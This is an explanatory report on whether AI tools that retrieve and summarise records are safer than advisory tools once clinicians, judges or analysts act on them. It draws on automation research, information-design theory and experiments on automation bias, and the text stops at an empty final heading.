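# Are AI tools that retrieve and summarise safer than AI tools that advise, once people act on them?

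## What retrieval-style and advisory tools do, and why the first are thought safer

Doctors, judges and intelligence analysts now often consult AI tools before they decide something. Retrieval-style tools find, extract or summarise existing material, such as a medical record, a judgment or an intelligence report (the source), without recommending an action. Advisory tools suggest a diagnosis, a choice or an action, which the user accepts or rejects. Many institutions treat retrieval-style tools as lower risk, reasoning that a person still makes the decision. That may be right, but it depends on how people behave once they have read a summary, and the evidence on that is mixed.

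### One patient and four tools

In Stanford University's *AI lets clinicians 'chat' with medical records* (2025), the hospital physician Jonathan Chen says that when an emergency patient arrives with chest pain, the admitting doctor needs the whole history, including past drugs, side effects and operations, but has little time to find it.

In an invented case, a doctor has to decide whether to give aspirin, a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, to a patient whose record runs to several hundred pages. The record includes a 2021 note, "possible reaction to aspirin, rash", and a 2023 note that the patient has since taken aspirin for headaches without trouble. Last month a cardiologist ordered a heart scan, and the result has not come back. The doctor could use any of four tools.

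| Tool | What it takes in | What it puts out | What the doctor still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The word "aspirin" and the record | Every note that mentions aspirin, including those of 2021 and 2023 | Reads the notes, reconciles them, chooses a treatment |
| Extractive summary | The record | Sentences copied word for word, among them "possible reaction to aspirin, rash" | Works out what the sentences mean together, chooses a treatment |
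| Generative summary | The record | New prose: "Patient with high blood pressure and an aspirin allergy" | Chooses a treatment, with the allergy as a given |
| Recommendation | The record and today's findings | "Do not give aspirin. Give clopidogrel instead." | Accepts or rejects |

The search misses the pending scan because the doctor did not ask about it. The extractive summary keeps the doubtful wording of the 2021 note, but the 2023 note may not be among the sentences it copies. The generative summary changes the meaning. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe this kind of error, in which "possible drug reaction" becomes "drug allergy", a pending investigation is left out, or an old medication appears as a current one, while the text remains fluent and largely accurate. They argue that people often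 treat a clinical summary as a faithful copy of the record, although writing one involves choices about which facts matter and how firmly to state them.

Only the recommendation names an action, but a doctor who has read nothing except the generative summary has little reason left to give aspirin.

### How a system writes an answer from documents

Many generative summaries and recommendations come from retrieval-augmented generation. In roughly six steps, a system fetches documents and a large language model (a program that has learned to produce text from enormous amounts of it) writes an answer from them. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (Sultana, Moosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on medical textbooks and gives its settings, so readers can trace how much of the textbook material does not reach the answer.

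1. Indexing comes before anyone asks a question. The system cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into a long list of numbers, an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The cutting matters more than one might expect. When Sultana and colleagues cut the text at a fixed length, with no regard for where sections and sentences ended, their system did about as well as a model with no textbooks at all.
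2. The user asks, and the system may rewrite the query. The system of Sultana and colleagues rewrites a patient's story as a search phrase of at most twelve words and removes personal details that would not appear in a textbook. In their example, a seven-year-old boy whose chest tightens when he plays in his mother's garden in spring becomes "allergic asthma pollen exposure Th2 IL-4 IgE class switching mediator". The system searches with this phrase as well as with the original question.
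3. Retrieval picks the candidates. The system compares the query's embedding *q* with each passage's embedding *d* by their cosine similarity, *q·d* / (|*q*||*d*|), which is 1 when the two point the same way and falls as they diverge. It keeps up to 150 of the closest passages. Some versions also count matching keywords.
4. Ranking thins them out. A second model scores each passage against the question, and the best six survive. The system then fits these into 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is somewhat under a thousand words of English.
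5. The language model writes. It can merge passages, reword them or leave parts out, and it can add things it picked up in training.
6. Citation links statements in the answer to the passages behind them.

The system selects on the user's behalf at every step after the question. With a full set of candidates, 144 of the 150 passages never reach the model that writes the answer, and the user sees none of them. There is a good reason to leave them out, as Sultana and colleagues observed that much longer inputs could make answers less accurate by adding noise. But the selection also limits the use of citations, which let the user check statements in the answer but not find passages that the ranking discarded.

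A product can use a method with "retrieval" in its name without being a retrieval-style tool. For example, Sultana and colleagues' system picks answers to multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, which is closer to diagnosis than to lookup.

Some summarisers skip the search. ChatEHR, a tool that Stanford's hospitals built into their electronic records, loads the patient's record into the model's context window, the text that a model can work on at one time. The clinician first chooses which kinds of data and which dates to include, so part of the selecting moves back to the user, who may not know what lies outside the chosen dates. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that a third of sessions used every available type of data.

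### The four stages of automation

Researchers who study automation in cockpits and control rooms have long had a vocabulary for this division of labour. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four stages at which a machine can take over work from a person:

- information acquisition, the gathering and filtering of data;
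- information analysis, in which the machine combines the data into an assessment of the situation;
- decision selection, the choice of what to do;
- action implementation, the carrying out of that choice.

The machine can do more or less of the work within each stage. In information analysis, for example, an alarm that names the fault does more than one that signals only that something is wrong.

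In the aspirin case, the search is information acquisition. The extractive summary is mostly information acquisition too, though picking eight sentences out of several hundred pages already involves judging what matters. The generative summary is information analysis, since it combines scattered notes into one account of the patient. The recommendation is decision selection. None of the four is action implementation, which would require something like software that places the drug order itself.

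The stages do not exactly match the split between retrieval-style and advisory tools, because a diagnosis can fall on either side. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, class an aid that only diagnoses a fault as support for information analysis, because the operator still has to plan the repair. Most doctors would call a diagnosis advice, and this report does too. Readers who see that "information" tools did well in an automation experiment should therefore check whether the tool reported readings or named the fault.

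### The assumption, and who relies on it

One serious argument for trusting retrieval-style tools more is that the user keeps the decision. A doctor who reads "possible reaction to aspirin" still has to work out a treatment, and in doing so may notice that the summary does not fit what the patient is saying. A recommendation lets the doctor skip that reasoning.

Users can also check a summary against its source. A doctor who doubts a claim in a summary can open the record and settle the matter, often in a minute or two. Doctors can't check a recommendation this way. They may learn whether clopidogrel was the better choice only from how the patient fares, and sometimes the outcome doesn't settle it either.

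A summary also gives the user no answer to anchor on. Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, even when they try to think afresh. This part of the argument has some experimental support. Manzey and colleagues cite studies of pilots and of military-style command decisions in which wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong information.

If all this holds, a user who is still thinking about the case and can check the source has a chance to catch an error in a summary. But every part of the argument depends on how users behave. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A doctor who has a summary may read the record less closely than one who doesn't, or may not open it at all, in which case having access to it won't help catch the error.

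In medicine, Stanford's hospitals rely on the assumption fairly openly. Nigam Shah, who led the work on ChatEHR, described it in the Stanford University article as a tool for gathering information, not for giving medical advice, and said that health care experts make all the decisions. Shah and colleagues report that clinicians also had to watch a training video that stressed verifying outputs before using them in decisions. But the software that produces the summaries also runs "automations", fixed tasks that screen patients' records, and some of these give advice by assessing whether a patient is suitable for hospice care or for transfer to another hospital.

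The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers judges in England and Wales, lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task and does not recommend using AI for legal analysis. This fits the assumption that retrieving and summarising are safer than advising. But the guidance also does not recommend AI for legal research, which is a retrieval task, because AI tools are a poor way to find new information that the judge cannot verify independently. It therefore distinguishes outputs a judge can check from those a judge cannot, which seems to me a better distinction than the one between information and advice. The guidance adds that judges "must always read the underlying documents", which greatly reduces the time saving that makes summaries attractive.

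Intelligence services have an older version of this division, between collecting and processing reports and assessing what they mean. A tool that condenses a day's intercepts counts as processing, and the analyst still writes the assessment. Similar reasoning applies to the summaries of asylum interviews that the UK Home Office has tried out with its caseworkers, and it has influenced medical software rules in the United States and the EU's AI Act.

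### What can go wrong, and what "safer" means

A hallucination is a statement in the output that is false or that the source does not support. Shah and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for statements that appear nowhere in the record, such as a procedure the patient never had. They call a statement an inaccuracy when it contradicts the record, such as a lab value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5. They estimated that 719 ChatEHR summaries contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each. Under the broader definition, that is 2.33 hallucinations per summary, though half of the summaries had one or none. In an earlier sample that they checked by hand, many of the mistakes were mixed-up numbers or errors in the order of events.

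An omission is a fact in the source that matters to the decision but is missing from the output. The Stanford method cannot detect omissions because it breaks a summary into single claims and looks for each one in the record. A summary that left out the 2023 aspirin note and the pending scan could still get a perfect score.

Automation researchers also use the word "omission" for a user's error: failing to act because the tool did not prompt the action. Skitka measured this in *Automation*, a report for NASA, with 80 students at a simple flight simulator. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and suggested responses, but it did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18, although both groups had the same gauges and the aided students knew that the gauges were always right.

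One kind of omission can lead to the other. If a summary does not mention the pending scan, the doctor may assume there is no scan to wait for. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating AI decision support in hospitals, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for clinicians' general habit of reading the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe. The framework predicts that this habit gets stronger as clinicians trust the system more. The proposal is theoretical and concerns alerts, so it would need testing on summaries.

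Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Manzey and colleagues distinguish several forms. Some people never look at the other evidence, others see that it contradicts the machine but follow the machine anyway, and a few look at the contradictory evidence without taking it in. In two earlier experiments they describe, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid, and most of those had not checked it properly. Only a minority of the participants who checked everything accepted it. This is encouraging for tools that give a source, as long as users open it.

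Here, "safer" means less harm after users have acted, at comparable benefit. This depends on how many of a tool's errors users catch, as well as how many it makes. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an advisory tool is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and users catch 6 of the errors, while a summariser is wrong in 6 cases and users catch 1. The summariser makes fewer errors, but users act on 5 of them, compared with 4 for the advisory tool. A real comparison would also have to account for how serious each error is.

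The condition about benefit matters because a tool can be harmless simply because nobody uses it. The aid made Skitka's students miss events they would otherwise have caught, and they followed its wrong instructions nearly two times in three. But they still responded correctly to more of the 100 events than the students without it, averaging 88.67 against 83.68.

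## When a summary settles the decision as a recommendation would

The doctor who had read only "aspirin allergy" could choose any treatment but had little reason left to choose aspirin. According to a theorem in economics, if people act only on a tool's output, a tool that supplies facts leads to the same decisions and mistakes as some tool that recommends an action. But many doctors, lawyers and analysts know other things or open the source, and then the choice of tool can make a difference.

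### A summary as a coarser version of the source

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines evidence A as more informative than evidence B if someone who has A can do at least as well as someone who has B in every decision, whatever the options and stakes. Blackwell proved that A is more informative if a fixed procedure, random or not, could produce B from A without any further information about the truth. He proved the converse only for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient can safely take a drug. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gives a more general form of the equivalence.

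Economists call the degraded evidence a garbling. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give the example of one noisy signal, which is a garbling of two independent ones because anyone who has two can discard one.

A summary is very nearly a garbling of its source, in Blackwell's sense. The tool produces it from the record, and processing the record can't reveal anything about the patient that it doesn't contain. A reader with unlimited time therefore never gains by reading the summary instead of the record, except where the language model adds useful medical knowledge from its training. But a doctor with ten minutes and several hundred pages would otherwise skim the record, and Blackwell's ordering need not rank the summary above or below a quick skim.

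### How facts can do the work of an instruction

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask how far one person can steer another by choosing what the other learns. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to be right. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report its result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works. The best investigation for the prosecutor always incriminates the guilty and also three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those are innocent.

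The makers of a summariser usually aren't trying to steer users' decisions, but the mathematics of information design applies even without that aim. Bergemann and Morris (2019) point out in *Information Design* that the designer in these models can be a metaphor, used to work out what behaviour a given supply of information could produce.

Giving a user facts can have the same effect as telling them what to do. A summariser's possible outputs can be sorted by what the user does after reading them. If the user is a clinician deciding whether to give a drug, one group contains the summaries that lead the clinician to give it, and the other contains those that lead the clinician to withhold it. An advisory tool could run the summariser out of sight and show only the name of the group, "give" or "withhold". A clinician who followed this tool would treat every patient exactly as before. The clinician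 would also have good reason to follow it, because if the risk is acceptable after each summary in the "give" group, it is acceptable on average across the group. This argument is the core of Kamenica and Gentzkow's proof that any scheme for revealing information can be replaced by a scheme of recommended actions with the same result.

The proof depends on the user's willingness to follow the recommendation, which economists call the obedience condition. Bergemann and Morris state it for any number of people, each of whom may already know something. For a single user, a recommendation of action *a* is obedient if, for every alternative *a′*,

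Σ *u*(*a*, *θ*) *σ*(*a* | *t*, *θ*) *π*(*t* | *θ*) *ψ*(*θ*) ≥ Σ *u*(*a′*, *θ*) *σ*(*a* | *t*, *θ*) *π*(*t* | *θ*) *ψ*(*θ*)

The sums run over the possible states of the world *θ*, here "safe" and "contraindicated". The prior *ψ* is how common each state is, *π* is the chance that the user holds private information *t* in that state, *σ* is the chance that the tool then recommends *a*, and *u* is how good or bad an action is in that state. In words, once the user accounts for what the recommendation implies about the patient, no other action looks better than the recommended one. Bergemann and Morris prove that a designer who can tailor recommendations to what people already know can bring about a pattern of behaviour if and only if the pattern is obedient. With several people, each must want to follow their recommendation when the others follow theirs.

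The theorem also assumes that using information costs nothing, that there is one designer and that everything happens in a single round.

### A drug and a missing contraindication

Suppose 5% of patients have a contraindication to some drug, a condition that makes it dangerous for them. Giving the drug is worth +1 if the patient is safe and −49 if not, and withholding it is worth 0. If a patient's risk of having the contraindication is *r*, giving the drug is worth (1 − *r*) − 49*r*, or 1 − 50*r*, on average, so the clinician should give it only when the risk is below 2%. With no information about individual patients, the risk for each is 5%, so nobody should get the drug.

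Now a summariser processes each record. It never adds a false contraindication, but it omits a real one 20% of the time. I call a summary clean if it mentions no contraindication. Out of 1,000 patients, the 950 who can safely take the drug get clean summaries, and so do 10 of the 50 whom it would harm. The risk after a clean summary is 10/960, about 1.04%, so a rational clinician gives the drug to all 960 patients, and 10 of them come to harm.

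An advisory tool that printed "give" for the same 960 patients and "withhold" for the other 40 would harm the same 10 people. Both recommendations are obedient, since the risk is under 2% after "give" and 100% after "withhold". The summariser left the decision to the clinician, but that makes no difference to these patients.

Both tools are well worth using. The net benefit is 950 − 490 = 460 per 1,000 patients, compared with 0 with no tool and 950 for a clinician who reads every record in full and misses nothing. This benefit depends heavily on the omission rate.

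| Contraindications left out | Clean summaries per 1,000 patients | Risk after a clean summary | Patients harmed if the clinician gives the drug | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 0% | 0 | +950 |
| 20% | 960 | 1.04% | 10 | +460 |
| 30% | 965 | 1.55% | 15 | +215 |
| 50% | 975 | 2.56% | 25 | −275 |

The break-even omission rate *m* solves 0.05*m* / (0.95 + 0.05*m*) = 0.02, which gives *m* = 0.019/0.049, or about 39%. Above that rate, the clinician should go back to withholding the drug even when the summary is clean, and should no longer follow a "Give" recommendation either.

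A drug company that controlled the summariser and cared only about sales would choose an omission rate of just under 39%. About 969 in 1,000 patients would then get the drug, and the clinician would be no better off than without a summary. The prosecutor's investigation has the same structure.

All this assumes that the clinician knows the omission rate, as the judge knew how the investigation worked. A clinician who believes that the tool rarely leaves anything out, when it omits half of the contraindications, is in the situation shown in the last row of the table. A clean summary looks the same at every omission rate, and scores that check only whether each claim appears in the record, like those at Stanford, don't measure omissions.

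### The uncaught error rate

A short inequality compares the two kinds of tool when users can catch some of their errors. The uncaught error rate is the share of cases in which the tool errs and the user does not notice in time. Let a summariser err in a share *o* of cases and let its users catch a share *v* of those errors. For an advisory tool, call the corresponding shares *e* and *w*. If an uncaught error does the same harm on average with either tool, the summary is safer only if

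*o*(1 − *v*) < *e*(1 − *w*)

In the drug example, *o* is 1%, because 5% of patients have a contraindication and the summariser drops 20% of contraindications. *v* is 0, because the clinician looks at nothing else.

Suppose a tool that summarises and a tool that advises each err in 8 cases out of 100. Readers of the summary have to work out the treatment themselves, and in doing so notice half of the errors, while users of the advisory tool notice a quarter. The summary then leaves 4 uncaught errors and the advisory tool leaves 6.

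The summariser can just as easily leave more uncaught errors than the advisory tool. In the earlier example, the summariser made 6 errors and the advisory tool made 10. People caught one in six of the summariser's errors (*v*) and six in ten of the advisory tool's (*w*), which left 5 uncaught errors from the summariser and 4 from the advisory tool. A low *v* is plausible because when a summary omits a fact, there is nothing on the page to look odd.

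When neither side is zero, the inequality can be written as (1 − *v*)/(1 − *w*) < *e*/*o*. A summariser that errs half as often as an advisory tool is therefore safer only if readers miss its errors less than twice as often as they miss the advisory tool's. Accuracy tests can measure *o* and *e*, but the catch rates depend on people, so a developer can't calculate them from the software. Where one tool's errors are more serious, the left side must also be multiplied by the average harm of the summariser's uncaught errors, and the right side by the average harm of the advisory tool's.

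### Where the equivalence fails

Users usually have some information of their own, which weakens any tool's influence on them. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, give the example of a regulator who wants to stop a depositor from withdrawing money from a bank that is equally likely to be sound or insolvent. Suppose the depositor gains 0.9 by staying if the bank is sound and loses 1 if it is insolvent. A regulator who controls everything the depositor learns can persuade the depositor to stay with an insolvent bank 90% of the time. If the depositor also has independent information that is right 70% of the time, the paper's formula lowers that maximum to 57%, and if the information is right 82.5% of the time, to 33%. These limits apply even if the regulator knows what the depositor knows.

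The detail in a summary is also useful when the clinician has private knowledge. Suppose, in the drug example, that the risk is 1% for a patient whose summary lists an old rash and 0.1% for a patient whose summary lists none. Both risks are below the 2% threshold, so an advisory tool that has seen only the record prints "give" for both patients. Each patient then mentions that her lips once swelled, which 80% of contraindicated patients would report and 5% of the others. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the risk rises to about 14% for the patient with the rash and 1.6% for the patient without. A clinician who has read the summaries withholds the drug from the first patient and gives it to the second, but a clinician who has seen only "give" can't tell them apart. An advisory tool could do as well by printing "give unless her lips have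 swelled" for the patient with the rash, but its designer would have to foresee what the clinician might hear at the bedside.

Most summaries also serve more than one decision. The relabelling trick works for one decision at a time, whereas Blackwell's test covers all of them. At an omission rate of 50%, the summary is useless for the drug above. But for a milder drug that does 29 units of harm instead of 49, the clinician can accept a risk of up to 3.3%, so the same summary, with its 2.56% risk, is worth 225 units per 1,000 patients. Someone who later uses the summary to decide about an operation or a diet may need facts that no drug recommendation would have contained. This is an advantage of summaries, but a fact omitted from a widely used summary is missing from every decision based on it, while a bad recommendation about one drug mostly affects that drug.

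A clinician who opens the record is no longer acting on the summary alone. In the prosecutor's case, Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little extra investigation after an incriminating result would make the judge better off. In the drug example, checking the record after a clean summary removes a 1.04% chance of a loss of 49. That is worth about 0.51, roughly half the benefit of treating a safe patient, so checking is worthwhile if its burden is smaller than that. But a clinician would open 96 records on average to find one contraindication, and might stop checking before then. If clinicians check a share *c* of clean summaries, the 10 harmed patients become 10(1 − *c*), and *c* replaces *v* in the inequality. How often professionals check has to be measured.

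An AI tool's output can influence whether anyone checks it. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a provider that advises a person who can review the case more closely, and the two share the losses from mistakes. Because starting a review has a cost, the provider does best by designing its advice around whether the person reviews at all, and the best advice can be the same for cases that call for opposite actions. The model concerns advice, but a clean summary may work in much the same way if clinicians take it as a reason not to open the record.

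People are also held accountable for overriding an explicit recommendation in a way they mostly aren't for disregarding a summary. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) builds on the observations that going against a recommendation can trigger an audit or a backlash, and that people tend to mind losses more than they value equal gains. Recommendations can therefore change what people want as well as what they believe, and the model predicts that people follow them too readily. Suppose, in the drug example, that the paperwork and blame for overriding "give" amount to a loss of 1 unit for the clinician. The clinician then gives the drug whenever the risk is below 4% instead of 2%, and could still follow a tool that missed 79% of contraindications. The clinician would not give the drug after a clean summary with the same omission rate, as long as nobody questions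 a decision to withhold it.

This is probably the best theoretical reason to prefer summaries, although they may also make it harder to tell who was responsible for a mistake. An investigator can find a bad recommendation on file, but if a summary left out something important, the file may show only that a clinician gave a dangerous drug.

### Effort, overconfidence and coarser information

The theorem assumes that users put in the same effort whatever the tool gives them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports an experiment that tested something close to this assumption. The 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and were paid for accuracy. They saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could search the web. The researchers had calibrated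 the estimates, so about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it rated it 50% likely to be true. In a second experiment, participants put in roughly a tenth less effort when they saw the AI's estimates than when they didn't. The damage was small in this study. The researchers estimated that participants' own findings were only 0.1 percentage points less likely to give the right answer overall, and 2.7 points less likely on statements that the AI rated as probably false. Accuracy rose from 68.9% without the estimates to 72.3% with them.

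Those participants could save their effort for the doubtful cases because the AI reported a confidence score. A clean summary usually comes without one, so a reader who puts in less effort after every clean summary also puts in less effort when the summary has left something out.

Participants also deferred to the AI too little, whereas automation bias would have made them defer too much. Whenever the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had adopted its answer. Letting the AI decide those cases and leaving the rest to people raised accuracy to 74.9%. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to people's overconfidence in their own findings. But their participants were amateurs, and they note that an earlier study of radiologists found instead that doctors judged their own information about right and gave the AI too little weight. So it isn't clear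 which bias to expect in a hospital or a law firm.

In the same experiment, removing most of the detail from the estimate did not measurably reduce accuracy on a single yes-or-no decision. When participants saw one of only three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) instead of the exact estimate, they were right 72.5% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 72.3% with full information.

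Giving people less detail may even help when they reason imperfectly. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes dividing an AI system's output into fewer categories to offset users' biases. Agarwal and colleagues report that the best design in Dreyfuss and Hoong's setting had just two categories, which amounts to a recommended action, and that it beat showing people the full estimate. The AI in that setting already knew everything the users knew, so users had no extra knowledge of their own, which would have favoured a summary. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) finds that the way information is presented does least to correct biased reasoning in the decisions where information would be most valuable to a perfect reasoner. Its applications include medical reporting.

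## Experiments that compare giving information with giving advice

Theory does not settle whether people catch more of a tool's errors when they read a summary than when they get a recommendation. Researchers have tested something close to this question since 1990, first with aircraft displays and more recently with doctors and AI systems. The older experiments mostly favour giving information over giving advice. The recent ones have conflicting results, partly because they differ in when people receive the advice and how much of the evidence they can still see.

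### Cockpits and control rooms

The early studies compared status displays, which describe a situation, with command displays, which tell the operator what to do. Crocoll and Coury (1990) asked people to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. An imperfect aid gave some participants the aircraft's status and others a recommendation. Its mistakes reduced performance more among those who had only the recommendation.

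Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots using them did worse than pilots with no aid, and the loss was larger with the command display.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied the aid's reliability in a simulated targeting task with 18 participants. When the aid was right 80% of the time, its errors reduced participants' accuracy more if it gave recommendations than if it gave information. When it was right only 60% of the time, the difference was not significant. Perhaps participants had stopped trusting the less reliable aid in either form.

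In 2014 a research team pooled 18 experiments, including these three, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The team counted a tool as more automated if it worked at a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of analysing information, or if it did more of the work within a stage. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. A tau of 1 would mean that performance improved with every increase in automation. Tau measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large the effect is.

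The result supports the assumption that information is safer. As tools did more, routine performance improved (tau 0.509, from 16 experiments), but performance after an automation failure got worse (−0.337, from nine), and so did situation awareness, the operator's grasp of the situation (−0.294, from 11). The trade-off was largest in the six experiments that compared tools that help analyse information with tools that help choose an action, where tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. The researchers' explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation and can take over when they have to.

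The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from Manzey's group. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

The larger problem in applying these results to summaries is that "failure" meant the automation stopped completely and the operator had to do the task by hand. A doctor whose summary omits the pending heart scan sees no sign that anything has failed. The meta-analysis comes closest to that case in its measure of situation awareness, where the team counted people who followed wrong advice or missed an event that the automation did not announce. That is also its weakest result. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, was unaffected in four and rose in two.

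### The same output in two wordings

A more direct test changes only the wording of a tool's output. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) ran one online with 438 clinicians and 516 lay people, reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*.

Participants read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

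One group had no AI. The others saw the output of a language model, worded either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). If the model detected no such risk, the recommendation version recommended medical help and the flag version showed no flag. Some groups got a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

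Participants responded differently to the two wordings, although both carried the same information. Given the instructions, a flag for violence implied calling the police as clearly as the recommendation did, so an ideal reasoner would have responded identically to both. The table gives the odds ratios for calling the police when the model suggested it. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and a ratio of 1 means that the model's output made no difference.

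| | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 (not significant) |
| Lay people | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 (not significant) | 0.99 (not significant) |

If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.82 raises that to about 55%, and a ratio of 1.57 raises it to about 40%.

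Without AI, participants treated the men alike regardless of race or religion. With the biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Lay people showed similar gaps, and clinical training gave no clear protection. With biased descriptive flags, neither group showed a significant gap. In an article for MIT, *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Nadis (2022) quotes Adam as explaining that a description "leaves room for a participant's own interpretation".

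This experiment is probably the best evidence that informing can be safer than advising, and it is one of the few recent ones to involve flawed information. But the flags did less harm partly because they had less influence overall. Lay people barely responded even to the unbiased flags. The researchers measured whether decisions differed by race and religion, not whether they were right, so the experiment doesn't show how much useful guidance people lost along with the bias.

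The estimates also don't rule out some bias. Among clinicians who saw biased flags, the odds ratio for African-American men was 1.12, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.76 to 1.65. That range includes 1.54, the odds ratio the researchers found with biased recommendations. The clinicians may also have ignored the biased flags for a reason that wouldn't apply to subtler errors. Adam and colleagues point out that the biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, and that clinicians may have found this unreasonable.

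Everyone in this experiment also read the call summary before deciding, so anyone who disagreed with the flag could rely on the summary on the same screen. The flag was shown alongside the evidence, whereas a clinical summary often replaces the evidence.

### Recommendations that arrive last

A later experiment with specialists suggests the opposite. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, studied the first minutes of treating badly injured children, when a team must quickly decide whether a child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

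The researchers first surveyed 19 physicians, 17 of whom wanted a decision aid to name the recommended treatment. They then tested two displays on 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma providers from six health systems. Both displays collected vital signs and examination findings as the case unfolded and marked which were abnormal. One also added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment at the end. The researchers chose cases from real patients in which the right decision was hard to determine.

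Each participant watched 12 cases. The narration for each lasted about 90 seconds, and participants had another 30 seconds to finish answering. Three cases came with no AI support, three with the information display and six with information plus recommendations. The researchers excluded one participant's answers because of technical problems, which left 816 decisions.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
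|---|---|---|---|
| Information against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendation against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Information and recommendation against information | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | 0.15 |

Only the display with recommendations did clearly better than no support. The two displays did not differ significantly, but with so few participants, this is weak evidence that they were equally good. The interval for the difference between them ranges from slightly worse odds with recommendations to more than double the odds.

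The recommendations were wrong a quarter of the time, but the researchers did not find that the wrong ones lowered accuracy. One reason may be that most participants had already chosen an answer when a recommendation appeared, so it couldn't anchor their first judgement. In about half of the decisions, they chose after hearing only the ambulance report and the first vital signs, before any findings from the physical examination. One emergency physician said that a conflicting recommendation "made me step back and consider why the AI was recommending something". Mastrianni and colleagues compare this to a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person reconsider it. The information display never conflicted with a participant's answer, which may be why it prompted less rethinking.

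The detailed counts suggest only modest rethinking. Participants saw a correct recommendation in 203 decisions. They switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 15 of those and kept a wrong answer in 51. They saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and abandoned a right answer in only two of them. In another 134 decisions, they moved on to the next case before seeing a recommendation.

Of the answers that participants settled on before the narration ended, 64% were right on the display that went on to make a recommendation and 55% on the information display, although both had shown the same kind of information by then. Part of this gap arises because the 64% leaves out people who later corrected a wrong answer, but there were too few corrections to explain all of it. Chance or the mix of cases probably contributed, so the odds ratio of 1.80 may overstate the effect of the recommendations.

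The researchers planted errors in three of each participant's 12 recommendations but none in the vital signs or findings, so the experiment compared error-free information with advice that was wrong 25% of the time. That favours information, which makes its failure to do better more striking. It also means the experiment can't show what happens when a summary misleads. Mastrianni and colleagues worry about this because participants criticised the recommendations freely but mostly regarded the synthesised information as objective.

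Other experiments on timing have produced mixed results. Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which people who saw a recommendation only after deciding accepted less of the advice, both good and bad. They also describe an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in which online workers made decisions about nutrition. Workers who saw the AI's explanation without its recommendation learned more than workers with no AI, but those who got a recommendation after deciding did not. An advisory tool might therefore help with the current decision but do less for later ones.

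### Signals that send people back to the evidence

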